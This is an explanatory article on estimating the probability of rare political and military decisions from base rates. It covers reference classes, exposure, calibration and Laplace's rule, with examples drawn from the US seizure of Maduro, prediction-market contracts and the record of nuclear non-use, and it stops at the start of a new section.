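# Forecasting rare political decisions from base rates: how likely a leader is to take an unusual military step

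## What does a base rate tell you about a leader's next move?

Some political forecasts estimate the probability that one person, such as a president or a dictator, will order a strike, an invasion or the use of a nuclear weapon. Intelligence analysts make these forecasts for governments, and volunteers in forecasting tournaments and traders on prediction markets make them in public. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often leaders in comparable positions have done the same thing. The base rate is only a starting point because it describes a group of past cases, and the leader in question may differ from that group or may already have decided.

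### Fixing the question

The forecast estimates how likely leader L is to order action A against country C by date D. An example question is "Will the US president order an invasion of Venezuela by December 31, 2025?" The probability means very little unless the question defines the action, the threshold that counts as doing it, and the deadline.

Polymarket, an online market where people bet on events, ran almost exactly that question. The contract paid out only if American forces began an offensive meant "to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The copy of the rules on Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* shows that one version ran from September 6 to December 31, 2025. On January 3, 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled this was not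 an invasion under the contract. Polymarket did pay out on another question, whether Maduro would be gone by January 31, and Fortune (2026) found one account that made more than $400,000 on it. A forecaster who expected American troops in Caracas that winter could therefore have won a bet on Maduro's exit and still lost one on an invasion. The version that ended in December would have lost under any definition of "invasion", because it expired three days before the raid.

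A base rate depends on which past cases are counted. The United States has used force abroad many times but has launched far fewer offensives meant to take and hold territory, and a percentage given in answer to "will he attack?" could be based on either count. The same problem is easy to see on betting sites. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran got stuck on the word "permanent", because the agreement in hand was an interim one.

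The answer should be worded as carefully as the question. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, and they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), Kennedy allegedly took that to mean better odds.

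### From past cases to a rate

Take some invented numbers. Historians follow 20 pairs of hostile neighbours for 10 years each, and count 8 attacks.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the present one, here the 20 pairs. The *exposure* is the number of cases or years in which the event could have happened, so 20 pairs over 10 years give 200 pair-years. The *base rate* is the number of events divided by the exposure, here 8 attacks in 200 pair-years, or 4 per 100. The *event rate*, λ, is the expected number of events per unit of time. If the forecaster applies the base rate unchanged to a new pair, λ = 0.04 a year. *Odds* are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Journalists use the word more loosely. Bloomberg's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test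 Prediction Markets* (2026) put the "odds" of the US acquiring Greenland by the end of the year at 16%, which is a probability. The odds in the strict sense were 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19.

The same 8 attacks give a different base rate if exposure is counted in crises. Suppose the 20 pairs went through 40 crises and each attack came out of a separate one. The base rate is then 20% per crisis. This figure suits a forecaster watching a crisis that has already begun, while the 4% suits one who knows only that two neighbours are hostile.

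A base rate also differs slightly from a *prior*, the probability a forecaster holds before considering the evidence in hand. A prior is a belief, though it may start from the base rate, which is a count. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Ryan Beck, a forecaster at the prediction site Metaculus, shows why the difference matters in politics. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. Now suppose that North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last 50 years (an arbitrary figure). Beck would still start from 5% for next year, but sees no ground for calling 5% the true chance, because a missile test is a political choice rather than a random draw.

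Since questions have deadlines, the forecaster has to convert a yearly rate to the window in the question. If events arrive at a constant rate λ, and a quiet month tells you nothing about the next one, then the chance of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The idea is to cut the period into many thin slices, each with a tiny chance of an event. The chance of getting through every slice without one is the product of all the no-event chances, which comes to e^(−λt). Whatever remains is the chance of at least one.

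| Event rate λ, per year | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.33% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 39% | 99% |

Dividing the annual rate works well for short windows. At 0.04 attacks a year, the chance of an attack in a given month is 0.04 divided by 12, or 0.33%. Multiplying the rate by the number of years overstates the chance over a long window. Ten years at 0.04 gives 0.4 expected attacks but only a 33% chance of at least one, because some decades have more than one. At a rate of 0.5, multiplying would give a 500% chance over ten years.

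A forecaster can convert a probability from one period to another by using the chance that nothing happens. If an attack within the year has a 10% chance, the chance of a year without one is 0.9. If the risk stays constant, the chance of an attack within a month is 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or 0.9%, and within a decade 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The one-year forecast should fall as the deadline nears and nothing changes, from 10% to about 5% after six months without an attack.

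The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the rate is constant. Attacks tend to arise from crises, so one-twelfth of the yearly rate will be too high in most months and much too low in a few.

### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the case for starting from a count of similar cases in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the Pentagon's research agency. They separated singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is thin and unreliable.

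Kahneman and Tversky's main example was planning. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens, the weather stays good, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one. Planners who think through the parts of their own project miss this, and Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting underestimates the planning fallacy. They suggested asking how long such projects usually take instead. They called these two methods the internal and external approaches. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gave them the names now in common use, *inside view* and *outside view*.

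The standard illustration of the outside view comes from Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The story makes the outside view look more accurate than it usually is. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy in this instance was "surely a fluke", and that a well-chosen reference class only shows roughly where the answer lies.

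The outside view can still use the details of a case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the forecaster make an intuitive estimate, then adjust it toward the class average by an amount that depends on how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes. Say an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the editor could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. That success rate corresponds to a predictability of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. If the editor's impressions had no predictive value, the estimate should be 4,000 for every book.

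Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the idea into a method for public works called *reference class forecasting*. The planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. In a class of 172 British road projects, 80% had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who wants at most a 20% risk of overrun therefore adds 32%, so a £100 million budget becomes £132 million. A planner who accepts an even chance of overrun adds 15%. The method was first used in practice in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup checked the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The figures for past rail projects implied that the budget should be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

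### How an order to attack differs from a road

For a road project, the reference class gives the forecaster a range of overruns, from which they can read off the one that matches the level of risk the client will accept. An attack either happens or it doesn't, so the reference class gives only the fraction of similar cases that ended in an attack. If that fraction is 4%, one outcome can't show whether it was a good forecast.

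Unusual military steps also have few precedents, so one new case can change the base rate a lot. If leaders attacked in one of five comparable crises, an attack in a sixth raises the base rate from 20% to 33%. By contrast, one more bad overrun among 172 roads changes any of the percentages by less than a point. Mellers and colleagues describe some of the risks that matter most as unique, with no reference class at all, though they note the reply that every event is unique in some way and that uniqueness depends on how one defines the class.

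An order to attack can also depend on one person, whereas a cost overrun has many causes, such as prices, ground conditions and late deliveries, that recur from project to project. That person may change course overnight, or may have decided weeks ago, in which case only observers are uncertain. The Polymarket account that profited from Maduro's capture was less than a week old at the time of the raid and had bet only on his exit and on war with Venezuela, which led to suspicions of insider trading. If those suspicions are right, its owner was nearly certain of the outcome while everyone else was relying on precedent.

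The people involved in a military decision react to each other. Unlike a project manager whose costs overrun, a leader who wants surprise has reason to attack when observers think it least likely. A leader may also mass troops to win concessions, with no intention of using them. The target can give way, arm itself or strike first. For these reasons, a base rate can be a poor guide to the next case even when the past cases were counted correctly.

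### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, so forecasters judge themselves over many questions. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them occur. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if Assad stays and 0.6² = 0.36 if he goes. A forecaster who says 50% on every question scores 0.25.

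Some professionals find that mark surprisingly hard to meet. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and their average Brier score was 0.280. The officials were giving quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, so these results measure intuition rather than the finished work of an intelligence agency.

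A Brier score of 0.25 is far too easy to beat when events are rare. Suppose 4 of 100 possible attacks happen. A forecaster who says 4% every time scores 0.038, and one who says 0% every time scores 0.040. The score barely distinguishes a forecaster who knows the base rate from one who thinks attacks never happen.

### Vivid threats and missed ones

People who neglect base rates judge by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, found that people pick the outcome that best fits their impression of a case, with little regard for how common that outcome is. In one of their experiments, described by Beck, participants read personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer. Some were told that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told the reverse, but both groups seemed to rely on the sketch and overlook the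 proportions. Similarly, a leader who masses troops and makes furious speeches looks like one about to invade, and it is easy to forget the leaders who did the same and then sent the troops home.

Adding detail to a scenario can make people think it more likely, even though it can't make the scenario more probable. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The average estimates were 0.14% for a break and 0.47% for an invasion and a break, although the second can't be more probable because every case of it is also a case of the first. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, and Tversky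 and Kahneman think people anchor on how likely a break would be once Russia had invaded. There is rarely a similar story for peace, because an attack can fail to happen in many ordinary ways that don't make a vivid scenario.

Friedman found a related bias among the officials, who tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were shown. Half of them saw a statement and half saw its opposite, so the two average probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 110% overall, and to more than 100% on 244 of 280 questions. He suggests that this bias may help explain why analysts inflate threats and overestimate the chance that the status quo will change. That explanation fits the Istanbul result, but the survey did not test it.

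Relying on the base rate alone is the opposite mistake. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky raised the same objection to their own correction, since forecasters who pull their estimates toward the average will almost never predict something exceptional. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. Their reply is right about probabilities, but a missed invasion may do far more harm than a false alarm. A government can account for this by preparing for war when the chance is 10%, without raising the estimate to 60%.

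Sometimes, though, a low base rate is wrong. Early in the pandemic, Beck notes, a forecaster could have observed that US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the last 73 years, or in none of the last 30, and estimated a chance between 0% and 20%. Inflation then surged, and Beck was among those who had stayed too close to the historical rate. Beck advises leaving a base rate if the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and keeping it when in doubt. Often the solution is to use a reference class that better fits the new conditions. For the hostile neighbours, that would mean starting from the 20% instead of the 4% a year once a crisis has begun.

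## Which past cases should count?

Choosing between the hostile neighbours' two base rates was easy because the forecaster only had to know whether a crisis had begun. The choice is usually harder in real cases. In December 2025, Nicolás Maduro was a Latin American president, a ruler whom American prosecutors had charged with drug offences, and the target of a US naval build-up. Each description puts him in a different group of past cases, and the groups have very different base rates.

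### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, borrow an example in which Reichenbach's rule fails. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. The crowd includes 10 boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than the crowd, but neither contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine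 which to use. The class of Canadian scouts is narrower still, but Alfred is its only member, so it has no other cases from which to estimate his chance.

The numbers in this version reveal that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but there were only ten payers, so at least one was both, and that can only be Alfred. With 11 payers, the counts would no longer show this, and the puzzle would work as intended. Even then, the forecaster may be able to draw a conclusion. Many philosophers follow Reichenbach in holding that two conflicting classes support no conclusion when there are no data on their overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often still possible.

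The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining probability differently rarely removes the need to choose a reference class. He found versions of the problem not only for people who define probability as a frequency, but also for those who define it as a physical tendency, a logical relation or a degree of belief. Forecasters who treat probabilities as degrees of belief need no reference class if their numbers only have to be consistent with each other, but then they have no reason to trust the numbers when they act. If their beliefs must also fit the evidence, they have to decide which past cases count as evidence.

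Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears once every probability is conditional. John Smith's chance of living to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption differs from his chance given some other description, and neither is *the* chance. That still leaves open which of the two an insurer should use.

Roth and Tolbert reply that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but their estimates differ for many individuals. The hospital can gather the patients to whom one model gives a much higher chance than the other, say 30% against 10%, and count how many were readmitted. The models can't both be right about that group, so the hospital corrects whichever is wrong, which makes it more accurate, and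 repeats the process until the two nearly agree.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that their method needs up to 34,000 observations to get two fairly good models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. The fullest list of American military interventions since 1776 has 392. Roth and Tolbert also accept that their method does not help with a single prediction about a single individual, so it would not help with a forecast about Maduro.

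Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem. In Höltgen's account, every probability comes from a prediction method, and someone chooses which features of a situation the method uses and how it turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably looked up women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors could have used another category without being wrong, because there is no true figure. Höltgen recommends that users pick a method that is well calibrated over the cases that matter to them.

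Höltgen concedes that this is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few predictions about very grave events, and an order to seize a president is such an event. The argument is more useful to a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions and chooses reference classes the same way each time. Repeated use gives that method a track record, which a single choice of class can't have, and Höltgen thinks good calibration in the past gives at least some reason to trust the next number.

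### What to count as one case

The forecaster first needs to choose a unit to count. Country-years are the easiest, because every country has one every year, but they treat a quiet year and a crisis alike. Leader-years track the person who gives the order, and the count restarts when somebody else takes over. Crises better reflect how attacks come about, but someone has to decide when each crisis began.

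Explicit threats seem closer still, but they are hard to count. In November 2025, Sentinel, a group of forecasters who publish weekly estimates of global risks, covered President Trump's threat to send troops or aircraft against Islamist rebels in Nigeria (*Trump threatens to send troops to Nigeria and denies Venezuela attack plans*, 2025). Trump made the threat in two posts and again to reporters, and his secretary of state posted about it too, so it could count as one threat or four. On Christmas Day the United States struck Islamic State targets in Nigeria. A forecaster could count this as a threat carried out, or leave it out because Nigeria's government had said it would welcome American help.

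In practice most people take whatever unit an existing dataset offers, so it is worth knowing what the main ones contain.

| Dataset | One case is |
|---|---|
| Military Intervention Project | A US military intervention, under a broad mix of definitions, 1776–2019 |
| International Military Intervention | Regular forces of one state moving or firing into another over a political dispute |
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | A threat, display or use of force by one state against another |
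| International Crisis Behavior | A crisis in which leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a raised chance of fighting |
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program | An armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year |
| Correlates of War | A war with at least 1,000 battle deaths |

Small differences in these definitions change which cases count. By late December 2025 the United States had killed at least 104 people in strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, declared a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers, and hit a Venezuelan port facility in a covert CIA attack. *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*, which lists 447 events worldwide, counts an event only if "regular armed forces" act inside another country. Under that rule neither the CIA attack nor strikes in international waters would count, but the blockade would almost certainly qualify as a militarized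 dispute under that separate definition.

Two lists of the same country's interventions can also differ in length. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) reports almost 400 US interventions since 1776, twice as many as in the Militarized Interstate Disputes data. According to the project's *MIP Research*, the list kept by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has a little over 65% of the project's cases. Over 244 years, that is 1.6 interventions a year on the project's list, 0.8 in the disputes data and just over 1 on the Congressional Research Service's list. The longest list isn't necessarily the best one to use, because many of its extra cases may be small operations that are little help in predicting whether a president would order a raid on a foreign capital.

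### When the event could have happened

Exposure is easy to overcount. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting, Steinhardt (2021) asked in November 2021 whether Joe Biden would still be president on November 1, 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the unfinished terms had ended by that point. Those five were not relevant to a president who had already served longer. Without them, the rate is 49 of 53, or 92%.

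A similar correction applies to American interventions in Latin America. Spain and Portugal ruled most of the region until the 1820s, so a count that starts in 1776 includes several decades with hardly any independent governments to attack. It also includes years when Washington had good relations with the country in question and there was almost no risk of intervention. Removing those years would raise the rate, but the forecaster would have to judge, a century later, which governments were on good terms with Washington in 1920.

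The condition used to select past cases also has to be something the forecaster can observe in advance. Crises in which the leader had already decided to attack have a base rate of attack close to 100%, but nobody outside the leader's circle can tell whether the present crisis is one of them.

### How far back to go

Half of the US interventions in Kushi and Toft's data took place between 1950 and 2019, a rate of about 2.8 a year, compared with 1.1 a year from 1776 to 1949. More than a quarter came after the Cold War, a rate of at least 3 a year. A forecaster who averages over the whole period gets 1.6 a year, roughly half the recent rate, because the average includes a long stretch when the United States was a much weaker power.

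A count of US interventions in Latin America that starts in 1945 may leave out the most relevant cases. Between 1905 and 1931, the United States deployed forces in 5 of 19 Latin American states and for a time took over 3 of them entirely, according to the Economic History Society's *Foreign intervention can bring stability…but stability is overrated*. Whether forecasters should include those years depends on how they think the president in office views the region. Those who believed Trump regarded it much as presidents did in 1910 had a reason to include them.

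Steinhardt raises the same difficulty about a war between France and the United States. The two countries fought an undeclared naval war at the end of the 1790s, and it's not obvious that this should affect a forecast for next year.

A forecaster can test whether older cases belong by calculating the rate with and without them. If the rate barely changes, the forecaster can keep them for the larger sample. If it changes a lot, the older and newer cases are two different classes, and the forecaster has to say which period the present resembles.

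### Similar cases or many cases

Roth and Tolbert observe that if an insurer insists on people identical to the customer in every way, the reference class is empty. Loosening the criteria adds cases, but they are less like the one being forecast. Widening the class therefore makes the estimated rate more precise but slightly less relevant to that case.

A rate estimated from many events is much more precise than one estimated from a single event. The Military Intervention Project includes about 133 US interventions in Latin America and the Caribbean. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, that rate was very probably between 0.46 and 0.65 a year. A single event in 76 years is compatible with any rate from 0.0003 to 0.07 a year, and the highest of these is more than 200 times the lowest. Estimating rates from so few events therefore requires separate methods.

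Past cases need to match the current one only on features that would change the leader's decision or ability to carry it out, such as whether the target has nuclear weapons or whether the attacking forces are already within range. Being on the same continent matters only if it is a proxy for such a feature. With enough cases, forecasters can test a feature by comparing how often leaders took the step with and without it. If the rates are about equal, no longer requiring that feature adds cases without changing the base rate much.

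Even a closely matching past case can mislead a forecaster. The obvious precedent for seizing Maduro was the American removal of Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, in 1989. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, puts the US force at 27,000 troops. Because Venezuela is far larger than Panama, an analyst reasoning from Noriega might have concluded that seizing Maduro would take an enormous invasion, for which the United States lacked the troops in the region. In January, the United States seized him in a raid without such an invasion and left the rest of his government in place.

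### Cases chosen because they ended in action

Gigafact's list of US interventions in Latin America runs from the invasion of Mexico in 1846 through Guatemala in 1954, Chile in 1973 and Grenada in 1983 to the removal of Noriega. It shows that such interventions have happened, but as a reference class it has no denominator, because it includes only governments the United States acted against. Calculating a rate also requires counting the governments that Washington wanted gone but failed to remove or left alone. Fidel Castro's Cuba is the best-known example, and there are others that few people remember because little happened.

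Suppose American presidents had tried to push out 30 hostile rulers and sent forces against 6 of them, a base rate of 20%. Someone who recalled all 6 attacks but only 2 of the 24 rulers who were not attacked would estimate 75%. Anyone who studies military build-ups by reading about the wars that followed them will likewise overestimate how often build-ups lead to war. Data on crises are safer than data on interventions because they include crises that ended without force.

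### Seizing Venezuela's president

A forecaster asking on December 31, 2025 whether US forces would seize Maduro during 2026 would have faced all of these choices. The table gives six classes the forecaster could reasonably have used. The last column converts each rate into the chance of at least one event in a year, using 1 − e^(−λ).

| Reference class | Events | Exposure | Rate per year | Chance in a year |
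|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military intervention anywhere in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1776–2019 | about 133 | 244 years | 0.55 | 42% |
| US help in bringing down any Latin American government, 1898–1994 | 41 | 97 years | 0.42 | 34% |
| The same, with Americans or their paid agents directly involved | 17 | 97 years | 0.18 | 16% |
| The same direct involvement, for one given country | 17 | 1,843 country-years | 0.009 | 0.9% |
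| US seizure of a sitting leader anywhere in the world, 1950–2025 | 1 | 76 years | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| US seizure of a leader who is in power and under US indictment | 1 | 7.6 leader-years | 0.13 | 12% |

The count of interventions comes from the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2022), which reported that 34% of the 392 cases in the Military Intervention Project were in the region. The country-year total is based on an assumed 19 Latin American states. The one ruler seized was Noriega. Only two rulers seem to belong in the bottom row, Noriega and Maduro. US prosecutors charged Noriega in February 1988, 1.9 years before the invasion. They charged Maduro in March 2020, and he had lasted another 5.8 years.

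The chances range from 0.9% to 42%, mostly because the classes cover different outcomes. The top three rows give the chance of an event anywhere in a region. Seizing Maduro would be one kind of intervention in one country, so it can't be more likely than an intervention of any kind in any country, and 42% is at most a ceiling. The third and fourth rows use the same events, and the chance falls from 16% to 0.9% only because the fourth row divides the risk among 19 countries.

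Dividing the region's risk equally among its countries is clearly wrong for Venezuela at the end of 2025, with an American fleet offshore. If Venezuela accounted for half of that risk over the coming year, the direct-involvement rate would imply about an 8% chance of its government being brought down. But the "half" is a judgement about the present case and can't be counted from past ones. The 8% also includes outcomes in which the government falls but the president does not end up in American custody.

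The count also depends a good deal on how the event is defined. In *The 14 Governments the US has Overthrown*, Kinzer counts 14 cases worldwide, starting with Hawaii in 1893, while the table has 41 in Latin America alone. In 24 of those 41, local actors, usually army officers, carried out most of the overthrow, with encouragement or help from Washington. A stricter definition of overthrowing a government would exclude most of them.

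Sempere (2025), in *Forecasts for drone attacks and AI time horizons*, reported on December 29 that Sentinel's forecasters saw a 90% chance of the United States intervening militarily in some Latin American country in 2026. That is more than double the 42% in the table. The forecasters knew about the build-up and the covert strike, and their question covered air strikes, strikes from ships and limited actions on land. A week earlier, they had put the chance of an attack on Venezuelan territory in the first quarter at 60%. On December 1, they had given Maduro a 45% chance of being out of power by the end of March, compared with 38.5% from Polymarket traders at the time.

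Each of these forecasts limits the probability a consistent forecaster could have given to a seizure, though none was about a seizure itself. A seizure by March would have counted as both an attack on Venezuela and Maduro's exit from power, so on the early December estimate its chance was at most 45%. That 45% also had to include the chance that he would flee, resign, die or lose his generals' support.

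The raid came three days into the year and is weak evidence for the 12% class over the 0.9% class. The indictment class is also a little suspect, because it has two members and is much easier to think of now that American forces have seized both.

### Building a class to get the answer you want

Steinhardt describes an article from before the 2016 US election that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning. Its author put Trump in a class of candidates who were good at attracting media coverage but who, "let's be real, could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, so the author started from a base rate of zero and raised it to 3% because Trump was polling well. But the class excluded anyone who could win, so its base rate would have been zero whatever had happened in past elections.

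Most loaded classes are harder to spot because their wording is accurate. At the end of 2025, someone trying to reassure the Venezuelan government could have pointed out that the United States had never seized a South American president. To alarm it, they could have counted Latin American strongmen who faced drug charges in the United States and had large American forces nearby. The only one before Maduro was Noriega, and American troops captured him, so the rate was 100%.

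A forecaster with enough features to choose from can get almost any answer. With ten yes-or-no facts about Maduro, the forecaster can either require past cases to match each fact or ignore it, which gives 1,024 possible classes. Many would contain no past cases, and many others would contain only one or two, where the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A forecaster who tries a few classes and stops when the rate looks right may not notice the mistake. A class is suspect if it took several conditions to describe and each condition happened to exclude an inconvenient case.

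### What helps

Steinhardt recommends using the simplest reference classes and adjusting only for factors that are objective and obviously important, such as age. For the chance that Biden would still be president on a given date, a simple count of presidents who had lasted 288 days gave 92%. Steinhardt also added up the separate risks of natural death, assassination, resignation or impeachment, and the collapse of the presidency, and got 84%. The second method accounted for Biden's age, which seems right for a man of 78, but it required several arbitrary choices, such as how much to lower his risk of death because he was rich. Biden was still president on that date, which is consistent with both estimates.

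A simple reference class can leave out the factor that matters most. For example, the class "Latin American presidents" gives Maduro in December 2025 the same base rate as the president of Uruguay.

Forecasters can also define the reference class in writing before they count. They would record the unit, the exposure, the starting year and the list they mean to use, and decide borderline cases before they know how those decisions will affect the result. The seizure of a sitting leader has at least two borderline cases. Noriega ran Panama as head of its armed forces but was never its president, and American troops captured Saddam Hussein eight months after driving him from power. Depending on the rule, the count for 1950 to 2025 is 0, 1 or 2. Writing the rule first prevents a forecaster from quietly changing it later. But the rule may still be a bad one, and someone who already knows the history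 can guess roughly what the count will be under each rule.

Steinhardt also suggests averaging over many ways of building the class, so that no single set of choices dominates. For Maduro, a forecaster might average the three narrow classes, treating him as the leader most at risk anywhere so that nearly all of the 1.3% falls on him. The ordinary average of 0.9%, 1.3% and 12% is about 5%. The geometric average, which is the cube root of their product, is 2.4%. Averaging usefully narrows the range from thirteenfold to twofold, but the result still depends heavily on which classes the forecaster includes. Ten versions of "Latin American presidents", for example, would outweigh the indictment class without adding any information.

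Averaging several people's forecasts partly avoids this problem, since they use different reference classes. On January 5, 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 42% chance that the Islamic Republic of Iran would fall that year, with individual estimates from 10% to 75%. Those at the low end cited how rarely regimes change in Iran. Those at the high end took Trump's threats more seriously now that Maduro was gone. The average doesn't show that the forecasters disagreed about whether Venezuela was a relevant precedent for Iran, and a reader would learn more from both arguments than from the 42% figure.

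Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, proposed a more formal procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). Experts list every past case that seems comparable, rate how similar each one is to the current case, and note which possible outcome it points to. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to turn those notes into a forecast. Because the experts don't give a forecast themselves, they have less opportunity to start with an answer and look for precedents that fit it.

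Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts who gave only their opinion picked the right outcome 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Forecasts were no more accurate when experts worked together.

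The improvement from 32% to 46% is substantial for a method that takes so little effort. But there were only eight conflicts, and some were business and labour disputes, which are very different from a decision to attack. The 60% is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because experts with direct experience of a similar case may forecast better whatever procedure they follow.

The test also scored people on picking an outcome, but a forecast of a rare event has to be a probability. Suppose an expert in December 2025 had compared Maduro with Noriega, rated 7 out of 10 for similarity, Castro, rated 6, and Hugo Chávez, rated 5. Of the three, American forces had seized only Noriega. Weighting by similarity gives 7/18, or a 39% chance of a seizure, and leaving Noriega off the list gives zero. The 39% is probably too high for the same reason that Gigafact's list makes a poor reference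 class. Noriega comes to mind because American troops seized him, while dozens of rulers who quarrelled with Washington and stayed in power do not.

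## How do you estimate a rate for something that has happened rarely or never?

Nuclear weapons were last used in war on August 9, 1945, in the bombing of Nagasaki (Morning Star, *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war*, 2026). By early December 2026, 81.3 years had passed without another use. The chance of another is above zero while nine countries hold these weapons, but dividing zero events by 81.3 years gives a base rate of zero. Every method of getting a small positive estimate from that record combines the count with a prior. When the count is zero or one, the choice of prior can change the estimate several-fold.

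### Laplace's rule

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published it in 1774. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and the trials are independent. Laplace used a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. If the event then happens S times in T trials, a given p made that record likely in proportion to p^S × (1−p)^(T−S). Averaging p with those weights gives the chance of the event in the next trial:

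P = ∫ p^(S+1) (1−p)^(T−S) dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1−p)^(T−S) dp = (S+1)/(T+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The answer also follows without calculus. The probability p is like a point dropped at random on a line, and each trial is like another random point. The event happens when the trial's point lands to the left of p. After T trials the line has T+1 points, which divide it into T+2 gaps. Someone who knows only the order of the points should think the next one equally likely to land in any gap. Since S trials landed to the left of p, there are S+1 gaps on that side, so the probability that the event happens on the next trial is (S+1)/(T+2).

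The rule in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, so the estimate never reaches zero. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He assumed that history began 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes the heavy ridicule this drew. But Laplace had added that anyone who knows why the sun rises should be far more confident.

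The rule is meant for people who know only the count, and its estimates are badly wrong when they know more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which the rule gives a 10-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. It would likewise give a leader who has governed peacefully for one year a 1 in 3 chance of attacking someone in the next, and a leader who has done so for 20 years a 1 in 22 chance.

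### Ten quiet years, two answers

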